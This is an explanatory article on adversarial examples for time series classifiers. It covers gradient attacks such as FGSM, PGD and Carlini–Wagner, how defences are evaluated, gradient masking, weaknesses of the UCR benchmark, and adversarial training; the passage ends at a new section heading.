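# Defences for time series classifiers against adversarial examples

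## What is an adversarial example for a time series?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the voltage trace of a heart or the hourly electricity use of a house. Time series classification means assigning one of a fixed set of labels to such a sequence, and a classifier is a program that learns to do this from series that people have already labelled. In *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz (2020) gives the example of a model that learns from electrocardiograms of healthy patients and patients with heart disease to predict whether a new electrocardiogram shows a disease. Many of these classifiers are neural networks, and small, deliberate changes to the input can make a neural network give the wrong label. An input changed in this way is an adversarial example. A defence is any method that prevents the error, catches it or limits its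 harm.

### The data and the networks

Most experiments in this field use the UCR archive, a public collection of datasets that began at the University of California, Riverside, in 2002 with sixteen sets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its last large expansion, from 85 to 128 datasets. Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series, so research groups can compare their results directly. Most of the series have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, though some of the 2018 additions are raw. In a series scaled this way, a change of 0.1 at one time point is a tenth of the series' standard deviation.

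The UCR archive has weaknesses that affect any defence tested on it. Some datasets are tiny. Beef, for example, has 30 test series, so a single series changes the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. It is also easy to report results selectively. Dau and colleagues showed this by inventing a deliberately foolish method, which discards the first quarter of every series, and picking twenty datasets on which it beat a standard baseline. Counting only gains of at least one percentage point as wins, the method won on 19 of the 85 datasets in the older version of the archive and lost or drew on the other 66. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) lists several larger and more specialised collections, including the MONSTER repository of much bigger datasets.

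Attackers have most often targeted the residual network (ResNet), which Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, adapted from image recognition and tested on 44 UCR datasets. It has three blocks of three convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the series and compute a weighted sum at each position. The filters in each block are 8, 5 and 3 time points long. A shortcut adds each block's input to its output, which makes a deep network easier to train. The network then averages over time and converts the result into a probability for each label. The same paper tested the fully convolutional network (FCN), which is simpler and has no shortcuts. InceptionTime, from the 2019 paper of the same name by Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues, runs filters of length 10, 20 and 40 side by side in each layer and averages the outputs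 of five networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is the best known, process the series one step at a time and carry a stored state from each step to the next.

### The definition and the budget

Let the original series x have n measurements and a true label y. Adding a change δ gives the attacked series x′ = x + δ. This is an adversarial example if the classifier labels x correctly but x′ incorrectly, and the size of δ stays within a limit ε, called the perturbation budget.

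The true label of x′ must also still be y. Anyone can check this for a photograph of a dog, but Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* that telling classes of time series apart may take considerable expertise. Instead of checking, researchers conventionally assume that the label is unchanged when ε is small, but this assumption can be wrong.

Two norms, or measures of size, dominate the literature:

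- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change at any single time point, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

Limits on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms favour different attacks. A change of 0.1 at every point of a 500-point series has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 2.24. A single spike of height 2.24 has the same ℓ2 norm, but its ℓ∞ norm is about 22 times as large. Shuffling the values of δ in time leaves both norms unchanged, so a jagged change and a smooth one can have the same norms, even if an engineer would spot one at once and miss the other.

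A threat model specifies the attacker's budget, knowledge and goal. A white-box attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. These goals are the same when there are only two classes.

Hiding a model's parameters gives limited protection, because a series that misleads one model often misleads another. Karim and colleagues used this transfer to attack a classifier that has no gradients and labels a series by its nearest neighbour under dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that allows stretching and shifting in time. They trained a "student" network to imitate the classifier's answers, attacked the student, and fed the resulting series to the original. In their black-box setting, the attacker had only the predicted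 labels and no access to the training data. They reported that the classifiers they attacked were susceptible on all 42 UCR datasets they tried.

### Four attacks, step by step

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss J, a number that grows as the output moves away from the true label. Gradient attacks instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the input to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each time point, how fast the loss changes as the measurement there increases.

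**FGSM.** The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient and takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

For example, a simple classifier might multiply each of four measurements by a weight and add the results to get a score. It assigns label A if the score is positive and label B if it is negative. Here the true label is A and ε is 0.1.

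| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Original x | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change δ | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Attacked x′ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

To lower the score, the attacker decreases each measurement that has a positive weight and increases each one that has a negative weight. Each change contributes −0.05, so the score falls by 0.2 and the label flips from A to B. Random noise of the same size would rarely flip the label. Of the sixteen possible combinations of increases and decreases at the four points, only this one makes the score negative, and four others bring it exactly to zero.

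Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score can move by ε · m · n, which grows with the length of the series while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε. If the example had 500 points and weights of the same size, the score could shift by 25 instead of 0.2. For a linear classifier, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the ℓ∞ limit shifts the score further. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build many of them, including LSTMs, to behave almost linearly because this makes training easier. Their experiments were on images, so they did not test this argument on recurrent networks.

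The perturbation in the table is a sawtooth. Taking the sign of the gradient moves every point by the full budget, so the change jumps between −ε and +ε wherever the gradient changes sign. Few heart or engine signals contain such a pattern, so it can help detectors find the perturbation and filters remove it. This led other researchers to design smooth attacks.

**BIM.** In a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can overshoot. The basic iterative method, from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many steps of a smaller size α and computes a fresh gradient each time:

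x′₀ = x

x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₖ, y)))

If a point has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation resets it to the nearest allowed value. On the four-point classifier, BIM does no better than FGSM because the classifier's gradient has the same sign everywhere.

**PGD.** Projected gradient descent has the same loop, with a projection Π that returns the series to the allowed region after each step:

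x′ₖ₊₁ = Π(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x′ₖ, y)))

Under an ℓ∞ budget this projection is the same clipping as in BIM. In practice, PGD differs from BIM by starting at a random point within the budget. The attacker can repeat it from many such points and keep the most damaging result. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated, more damaging points might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

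**Carlini–Wagner.** The three attacks above fix the budget and raise the loss as far as they can. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead searched for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Here Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before conversion into probabilities, and t is the attacker's target label. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once label t has the highest score; a larger κ requires a wider margin. In the untargeted version, f is the true label's score minus the highest other score. The constant c balances the two terms. Too small a value keeps δ near zero and leaves the label unchanged, while too large a value makes δ bigger than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that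 works.

Carlini and Wagner kept every image pixel between 0 and 1 by using the change of variable xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1) and optimising over v. A series scaled to mean zero has no such limits, so it does not need the change of variable. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks, gives the objective without it.

On the four-point classifier, the attack would settle just above a change of 0.05 per point, about half the change FGSM made. However, it is slow. When comparing versions of the objective, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient. Because the attack sets no limit on δ in advance, a high success rate means little unless we also know how large the changes were.

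### The first large demonstration, in 2019

When Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues wrote *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), they knew of only one earlier study on time series, which had attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. They trained a ResNet on each of the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, using the standard splits, and attacked the test series with FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.1. They then gave the same attacked series to an FCN that they had not used to create the attacks.

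| Test | Accuracy lost, FGSM | Accuracy lost, BIM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, average of 85 datasets | 43.2 | 56.89 |
| ResNet, Beef (pure or adulterated meat) | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| ResNet, FordA (engine noise) | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| ResNet, SmallKitchenAppliances | 38.4 | 57 |
| FCN, series made against ResNet | 38.2 | 42.8 |

The paper reports these losses as percentages, but they are most likely percentage points, because the two Beef figures correspond to exactly 17 and 20 of that dataset's 30 test series. Accuracy fell on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, where the network had overfitted a very small training set and its original accuracy was only 30%.

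The exceptions fit the linear account fairly well. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 points, was the second hardest dataset to attack, and in the paper's plotted example FGSM needed ε ≥ 0.3 to change the label. Three simulated datasets were also among the six hardest, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggested was because people had designed their classes to differ in ways that a small change cannot remove. On FordA, a larger budget helped BIM, which reduced accuracy almost to zero, but it did not help FGSM, because its single long step overshot.

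The averages are best read as a lower bound on the damage an attacker could have done, because Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose ε by rule of thumb, left BIM's other settings at their software's defaults, and ran neither PGD nor Carlini–Wagner. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports the same weakness outside the archive, in a CERN network that classifies readings from beam-loss monitors to help align equipment in the Large Hadron Collider. The network classifies overlapping windows of a longer scan, and under attack some errors persisted across adjacent windows.

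### Who might attack, and how

An attacker needs a motive for causing a wrong label and a way to change the values in the series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that a coffee trader could alter the light spectrum of cheap Robusta beans so that a food test labels them as Arabica. (A spectrum is ordered by wavelength, but classifiers treat it as a time series.) They also mention electricity thieves, developers of malicious phone apps and people who tamper with medical records to obtain reimbursement. Karim and colleagues add medical devices that give wrong diagnoses and seismic monitors that raise false alarms.

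These scenarios are hypothetical. The closest real incident is the diesel emissions scandal, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues cite as proof that such attacks are real. The scandal shows that manufacturers had a motive to cheat a sensor-based test, but the suspicion concerned the cars' emission control systems, and no one had computed a perturbation against a neural network.

The attacker's access varies widely between these cases. Someone who submits a file, such as a spectrum or a medical record, can edit every number in it, as the four formulas assume. Someone who can only influence what a sensor measures has much coarser control, but this does not always protect the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and the classifier still mislabelled a large fraction. The formulas also assume that the attacker has the whole series, whereas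 an attacker who disturbs a live signal must act before the later measurements exist. Processing between the sensor and the network matters too. The CERN work places normalisation and padding in front of the network as differentiable operations, so that the attack acts on the system as deployed. Attacks built for time series add further constraints of this kind.

### The families of defence

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked series so that it learns to label them correctly. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate test that flags suspicious inputs, often by treating them as anomalies. Selective classification lets the model abstain when its confidence is low, which reduces errors but also coverage. Other defences apply noise, masks or filters to the input before classification to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the signal. Certified defences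 aim to prove mathematically that no change within a stated distance can alter the prediction, whichever attack produced it.

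## How is a defence tested, and what does its score mean?

To test a defence, researchers run one or more attacks on the test series and count the errors. Clean accuracy is the share of series that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. For example, *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) reports that an undefended InceptionTime had an average clean accuracy of 0.823 on the UCR archive and a robust accuracy of 0.437 under PGD at ε = 0.1. This robust accuracy depends on several choices about the attack and about how to count. Some papers also report attack success rate, the share of series on which the attack succeeds, but they define success differently.

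### Which series count

Take a test set of 100 series with two classes, where the model classifies 80 series correctly. An attack makes 48 of those 80 wrong. It also changes the label of 16 of the 20 series that the model had already got wrong, and with only two classes this makes them right. The same attack then gives five different scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Predictions that the attack changed | 64% |
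| Correct predictions that the attack made wrong | 60% |
| Predictions that the attack left unchanged | 36% |
| Robust accuracy, with the 16 accidental corrections counted as correct | 48% |
| Robust accuracy, with them counted as errors | 32% |

All of these conventions are plausible. *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) uses the first as its success rate. The CERN work on *Crystal Collimator Alignment* uses the third as its robust accuracy, so a reading the network misclassifies both before and after the attack counts as robust.

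An attack can accidentally correct a misclassified series, depending on the label it starts from. A gradient attack raises the loss for one label. If that is the true label, a misclassified series normally stays misclassified. If it is the model's own prediction, the attack pushes the misclassified series away from the wrong class, possibly into the right one. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made their attacks without using the test labels, so their average drops in accuracy may include some of these corrections and understate the damage. A worst-case test should use the true label, even though a real attacker may not know it.

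### Steps, restarts and combined attacks

An attack can fail because it stopped after too few steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends doubling the number of steps to check that the attack's success rate does not rise, and trying at least ten random starting points. On common image datasets, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough, though the guide cites one case that needed a million. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so testing with a low step count makes a defence look safer than it is.

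The size of the steps matters too. Han ran PGD for 1,000 steps of 0.0005, starting very close to the original series. Those steps can move each time point by up to 0.5, five times the budget. With 100 steps of the same size, the attack could have moved each point by only 0.05, half the budget.

Averages for separate attacks can also hide how weak a defence is. Suppose that a model keeps 60% accuracy under each of two attacks, but they break different series. An attacker who can try both leaves only 20% correct. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a series as robust only if it survives every attack:

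robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ

Here N is the number of test series, and cᵢₐ is 1 if the model classifies series i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Combining attacks helps only if they differ, and BIM and PGD are nearly the same. The combined score is still an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, because attacks that weren't tried might fool it on more series.

A score at one budget also does not show how fast accuracy falls as the budget grows. The undefended CERN network had a clean accuracy of 0.939. Its robust accuracy was 0.872 at the smallest budget in the CERN tests, 0.794 at twice that budget and 0.392 at four times. The first two results alone would lead a reader to think the network fairly robust. A curve of accuracy against budget prevents this mistake, provided it extends far enough for the attack to succeed on every series.

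### What ε means on a scaled series

On a scaled series, ε is in units of standard deviations. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of the original series converts it to physical units. For a heart trace with a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, ε = 0.1 is 0.02 millivolts.

Robust accuracies at the two common budgets, 0.1 and 0.3, are not comparable, because the larger budget allows a perturbation with nine times the energy. The squared values of a scaled series with n points add up to n, while those of a perturbation that uses the full budget ε at every point add up to ε²n. The perturbation therefore has 1% of the signal's energy at ε = 0.1 and 9% at ε = 0.3, which correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of 20 and about 10.5 decibels.

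Neither number comes from a property of time series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues followed earlier papers on images when they chose 0.1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a tenth of their range, but a time series has no fixed range. A sine wave with standard deviation 1 spans about 2.8 units from trough to crest, so 0.1 is about 3.5% of its range. A series with the same standard deviation but rare, tall spikes spans much more, so 0.1 is a smaller share of its range.

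A useful check for images is also unavailable for scaled series. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that budget. Because scaled series have no fixed range, no single budget is large enough to do the same to all of them.

The same ε can be large for one series and tiny for another. If a trace is flat except for one tall spike, the spike determines most of the standard deviation, and a change of 0.1 may be larger than any detail in the flat part. In a noisy vibration signal, the same change is hard to distinguish from the noise. Some datasets are not scaled. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) used 85 UCR datasets; 70 were already scaled and nine had to be scaled by hand. If the raw values run into the hundreds, a budget of 0.1 is negligible, and any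 network will seem robust.

A better way to choose ε is to measure the sensor's noise. The CERN team based ε on the noise in ordinary beam-loss readings. It also found a problem with attacking scaled data directly. When a system scales each window itself, every input that reaches the network has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing a single scaled value usually breaks this, so the ε-neighbourhood of a scaled series contains points that no real signal could produce.

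At CERN, an attack that ignored the system's scaling and padding gave a robust accuracy of 0.095. The figure rose to 0.767 when the team passed the same attacked series through the real system and enforced the real budget. An attack designed around the whole system gave a slightly higher figure, 0.794, so the first attack probably caused some errors that the second did not, which is a good reason to combine attacks.

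### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence, using knowledge of that defence. Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks have very limited value, because standard attacks and their default settings were tuned on older defences. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but the defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

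For example, a defence might round every measurement to one decimal place before classification. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and FGSM and PGD cannot use it to choose a perturbation. Adversarial examples still exist, and an adaptive attacker can search for them by including the rounding when computing the prediction but leaving it out when computing the gradient. This works because the rounded series is close to the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.

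The rounding defence is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients do not lead the attacker to them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design. They distinguish three causes: operations with no usable gradient, such as rounding; randomness, which changes the gradient each time it is computed; and very long chains of computation, which make the gradient almost zero or extremely large. Masking can also arise by accident during training, and a defender may mistake it for robustness.

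Several results suggest that masking is present, or that the attack has a fault:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterated one.** More steps should find at least as many errors, so the iterated attack is probably stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more. If the extra knowledge makes the attack worse, the gradients are probably misleading.
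- **A very large budget does not bring accuracy to zero.** With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the whole series with one from another class.
- **A larger budget does not increase the success rate.** Every change allowed under the small budget is still allowed under the large one.
- **Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

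The first sign of gradient masking appears in Han's results for defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. FGSM reduced accuracy to 0.480 and PGD reduced it to 0.457, but three other iterated attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, left it between 0.571 and 0.580. Those three attacks also try to keep the change small or inconspicuous, so the comparison does not prove masking, but it makes the higher scores doubtful.

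These signs can also mislead, since a larger budget did not help FGSM against an undefended network on FordA either. Passing the tests can mislead as well. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes black-box attacks beating white-box ones as "a canonical signature of gradient masking". Its own image defence shows the opposite, reassuring order, with 81.81% accuracy under a black-box attack and 76.63% under a white-box one. But this defence is randomised, and Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that randomness also makes black-box attacks fail, so the order is weaker evidence than it would be for a model without randomness.

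### Randomised defences

Some defences add noise to the input or hide parts of it, with a new random draw each time. One of Han's sets each measurement to zero with probability 0.5. A gradient from a single draw is then zero at about half of the time points, and the attacker learns nothing about them. A fair test averages the gradient over many draws. If t is one random alteration of the input and K is the number of draws, the attacker follows

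(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓJ(tₖ(x), y)

which approximates the gradient of the average loss. This is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It finds changes that work against most draws instead of one lucky draw.

The number of draws per attack step has a large effect on measured robust accuracy. *DRIFT* (2025) ran PGD against a randomised image defence with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 percentage points at the smallest perturbation budget and by about 19 at the larger ones. At the largest budget, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered it by 6.34 points, so accuracy had not levelled off by 20 draws.

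Averaging may not be enough either. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace the results of a defence that adds noise to an image, then removes it with a generative model. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. Two later groups used averaged gradients and got about 46%, and a third got 16.8% by fixing the random draw so that the attacker knew it. The third test assumes a stronger attacker, since the draw would be secret in practice, but it shows how much of the defence's strength came from hiding the draw. Liu and Wei argue that only the robustness that remains when the draw is fixed is genuine.

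Randomness can also make the score too low. If the tester classifies each attacked input only once, an input that the defence usually classifies correctly may be counted as an error. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) therefore separates making the attack from scoring it, and classifies each finished adversarial example many times. Rescoring examples from an earlier attack in this way gave substantially higher robust accuracy than first reported.

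These measurements all come from images, but averaging works the same way for time series. Han averaged clean accuracy over five runs because of the randomness, but does not list gradient averaging among the attack settings. One of the defences picks a random alteration at each pass and is meant to disrupt gradient-based attacks. Its robust accuracy of 0.543 under PGD could therefore reflect gradient masking, and checking this would require a test with EOT.

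### Did the true label survive?

All these scores are computed on the assumption that a small change leaves the true label intact. Belkhouja and Doppa (2023), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, argue that ℓp limits do not capture what makes two series similar, so a change within the budget can move a series into another class. Instead, they limit the change in statistics such as the mean and standard deviation. If the true label has changed, the classifier may be right to change its answer, and robust accuracy then understates its quality.

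Pialla and colleagues looked for such changes with a second classifier, which gave each attacked series the label of its nearest neighbour under DTW. On most datasets, most series got the same label before and after the attack. On three (EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian), all the attacked series were assigned to a single class. The paper's totals are inconsistent. Pialla and colleagues state a total of 22 datasets, list 18 where most series kept their label and three where they did not, and then give the result as 19 out of 23. On either count, the share of datasets where most series kept their label is between 80% and 90%.

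The check is useful but weak. A nearest-neighbour classifier makes mistakes, and Karim and colleagues had already shown that attacks can fool one, so an unchanged prediction does not prove that the true class is unchanged. Pialla and colleagues conclude from the three failures that the underlying classes changed, but a small perturbation is unlikely to turn every series in a dataset into the same class. A difference in scale between the attacked and reference series could produce the same result, so these datasets need a closer look before anyone counts them as real label changes.

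More direct evidence comes from a dataset of digits that people wrote in the air, one of the few datasets where readers can check the examples by eye. The attack changed the prediction for 82.9% of the series, yet the plotted examples look the same as the originals and are still readable as digits.

For some UCR datasets, it is unclear what it would mean for an altered series to keep its label. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced all 128 datasets in the archive to their origins. PigAirwayPressure comes from a study of whether breathing pressure could reveal bleeding, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the trace. In ECGFiveDays, the task is to identify which of two dates a heartbeat was recorded on. Editing the numbers cannot change the pig or the date, so the label always remains correct, but no expert could confirm it from the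 series.

### What an average over the UCR archive measures

Robustness papers often average their scores over the whole archive. In *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) tested how much the order of the time points matters in the archive's datasets. They shuffled every series in a dataset in the same random way. For example, the fifth value of every series might move to position 80. This destroys shapes and trends but keeps values from the same time point aligned across series. They then trained two time series classifiers on the original and the shuffled data, five times each.

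Shuffling barely changed accuracy on 38 of the 112 datasets with series of equal length (34%) for one classifier, and on 36 (32%) for the other. "Barely" means that accuracy was at least as high on the shuffled data, or lower by no more than the sum of the two standard deviations across runs. Doubling that allowance raised the share to about half. Small datasets meet this criterion more easily because their accuracy varies a lot between runs, so the exact share is uncertain. In many cases the reason for the small change is plain. In Strawberry, for example, each position is a fixed wavelength of light, and in other datasets someone has cut and aligned the series so that the telling feature is always in nearly the same place.

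Zhang and colleagues' result affects how to read a robustness average, although they did not run any attacks. On perhaps a third of the archive, the classifier can succeed by reading values at fixed positions. High robust accuracy there is evidence that a defence protects classifiers of tabular data, but poor evidence that it would protect a monitor that must find an irregular heartbeat wherever it occurs in a recording. This probably matters most for defences that smooth or mask neighbouring points, since these rely on the order in time.

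In their audit, Swelam and colleagues judged that 52 of the 128 datasets do not pose a real prediction problem, and that only 38 pose a real one with measurements over time. They also found that in 41 datasets the test set is not independent of the training set. In PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series are exact copies of training series. This is especially a problem for adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked versions of the training series. When a test series is a copy, the model has already trained on attacked versions of that same series, so its robust accuracy there may not carry over to new data.

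The archive also lists several channels of some recordings as separate datasets, so those recordings are counted more than once. A plain average gives every dataset the same weight, whether it has 30 test series, like Beef, or 16,800, like Crop. Such an average can still help compare two defences under the same attack if the gap is large and appears on many unrelated datasets. Separate results for the 38 real temporal tasks would be more useful for estimating how a defence would do on a real sensor, although about a quarter of those tasks also have overlapping training and test data.

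## How does adversarial training work, and how much does it help?

In adversarial training, developers attack a network during training and teach it to give the attacked series their original labels. Han calls it one of the most powerful defences, but adds that it needs a lot of computing and often works poorly against unfamiliar attacks. In Han's experiments and a study at CERN, adversarial training raised robust accuracy against white-box attacks on time series by about 5 to 19 percentage points. Several more impressive results come from weaker tests.

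### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss on the training series small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each series with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training series. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Statisticians and engineers had studied such min-max problems for decades as robust optimisation. Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 that training an image network this way, with PGD as the attacker, made it resistant to PGD and similar attacks.

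Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training series with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each series, from a random start within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked series, using the original labels.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
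5. Discard the attacked series and draw the next batch.

The four-point classifier from the first section shows how adversarial training can change the weights. Its score was 0.1, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 could lower it by ε · Σ|wᵢ| = 0.2, enough to flip the label. If training moved all the weight to the first time point, giving weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the score would rise to 0.4. The attacker could still lower it by only 0.2, so the label would not change. A classifier trained this way relies on differences larger than ε and ignores many smaller ones. Some of those may have been useful, so accuracy on clean data can fall.

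Adversarial training is slow because it has to generate adversarial examples during training. Han used 40 steps of PGD, so each weight update needed about 41 gradient calculations instead of one, and training InceptionTime took 22 times as long as without a defence.

### A test on handwriting, and TRADES

A benchmark from 2020 tested adversarial training on 2,858 handwritten characters from 20 classes. Each series has 206 time steps and three channels, which record the pen's horizontal and vertical movement and the force on its tip. The researchers scaled the data to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and tested at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3 with five attacks:

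- **Random noise:** 100 random perturbations, of which the attacker keeps the most damaging.
- **FGSM:** 100 random starts.
- **PGD:** 10 random starts of 100 steps each.
- **Boundary attack:** a black-box attack that starts from a misclassified input and moves towards the original series while the label stays wrong.
- **SIMBA:** a black-box attack that changes one point at a time by +ε or −ε, whichever lowers the probability of the predicted label more.

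The worst of these attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to almost 0%. Adversarial training made the network more robust to both the white-box and the black-box attacks, though the benchmark gives robust accuracy only as curves. Clean accuracy fell from 98.16% to 95.40%, so errors on the 869 test series rose from 16 to 40.

The same benchmark tested TRADES, a 2019 method from image recognition that lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Its objective has two parts:

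minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ [ J(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + β · max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(xᵢ), p(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ]

The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean series. In the second, p is the network's output probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The second part penalises any change in the network's prediction caused by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the prediction is right. The parameter β, which the benchmark writes as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two parts. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, while a large β favours stable predictions over correct ones.

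| Training | Clean accuracy | Errors in 869 series |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.16% | 16 |
| Adversarial training | 95.40% | 40 |
| TRADES, β = 0.01 | 95.63% | 38 |
| TRADES, β = 0.1 | 97.70% | 20 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 95.05% | 43 |
| TRADES, β = 5 | 90.10% | 86 |
| TRADES, β = 10 | 88.61% | 99 |

Higher values of β made the network more robust, but the two highest clearly lowered clean accuracy. At β = 10 the network labelled only 92.99% of the training series correctly, so overfitting does not explain the drop. The smaller differences are less certain, because β = 0.01 barely changes ordinary training yet did about two points worse than β = 0.1. Chance variation between training runs could explain that gap and part of the 2.76 points that adversarial training lost.

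The researchers also added layers inside the network that average similar positions to remove noise. Combining these layers with adversarial training slightly reduced both robustness and clean accuracy, which fell further to 94.71%.

This test is fairly careful, with restarts, true labels and more than one kind of attack, but the five attacks are not equally demanding. Random noise is only a baseline, and the boundary attack minimises the ℓ2 norm, so many of its perturbations exceed the ℓ∞ budget and do not count. The tests also stop at the budget used in training, so the curves do not show how quickly the protection fades beyond it, or whether accuracy eventually reaches zero, as it should if the gradients are sound.

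### Attacked series made only once

One version of adversarial training needs less computation because it doesn't run PGD throughout training. It attacks the undefended network once, adds the attacked series to the training set, and trains a new network on the combined set. However, the attacked series exploit the weaknesses of the undefended network, and the new network has different weights and may have different weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues considered a related defence for image classifiers, which trained a network on attacks made against similar networks. They noted that PGD could still reliably find adversarial examples for the defended network.

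Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019), in *Improving Robustness of time series classifier*, added perturbed series to the training sets of eight UCR datasets. In their main white-box method, the network's gradient sets the direction of each change, and the slope of the series at that point sets its size, up to 0.33. On CricketX, accuracy under the BIM attack rose from 20.8% to 72.05%, while accuracy on clean data stayed at about 79%. On TwoLeadECG, accuracy under BIM rose from 0.4% to 31.69%.

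These comparisons overstate the benefit of the defence. Sarkar and colleagues tested their networks on attacked series from the 2019 study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who had made those series to fool their own ResNet. The low figures therefore come from a white-box attack, while the high figures come from series made to fool a different network. Even an undefended network does better against series made for another network, as the FCN did in the 2019 study.

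Adversarial training helped against the CricketX series that Sarkar and colleagues tested. Accuracy was 72.05% when they used the gradient's direction for each change, but 31.03% when they chose the direction at random. A new attack on the trained network could still do much more damage.

### A smooth attack, and training against it

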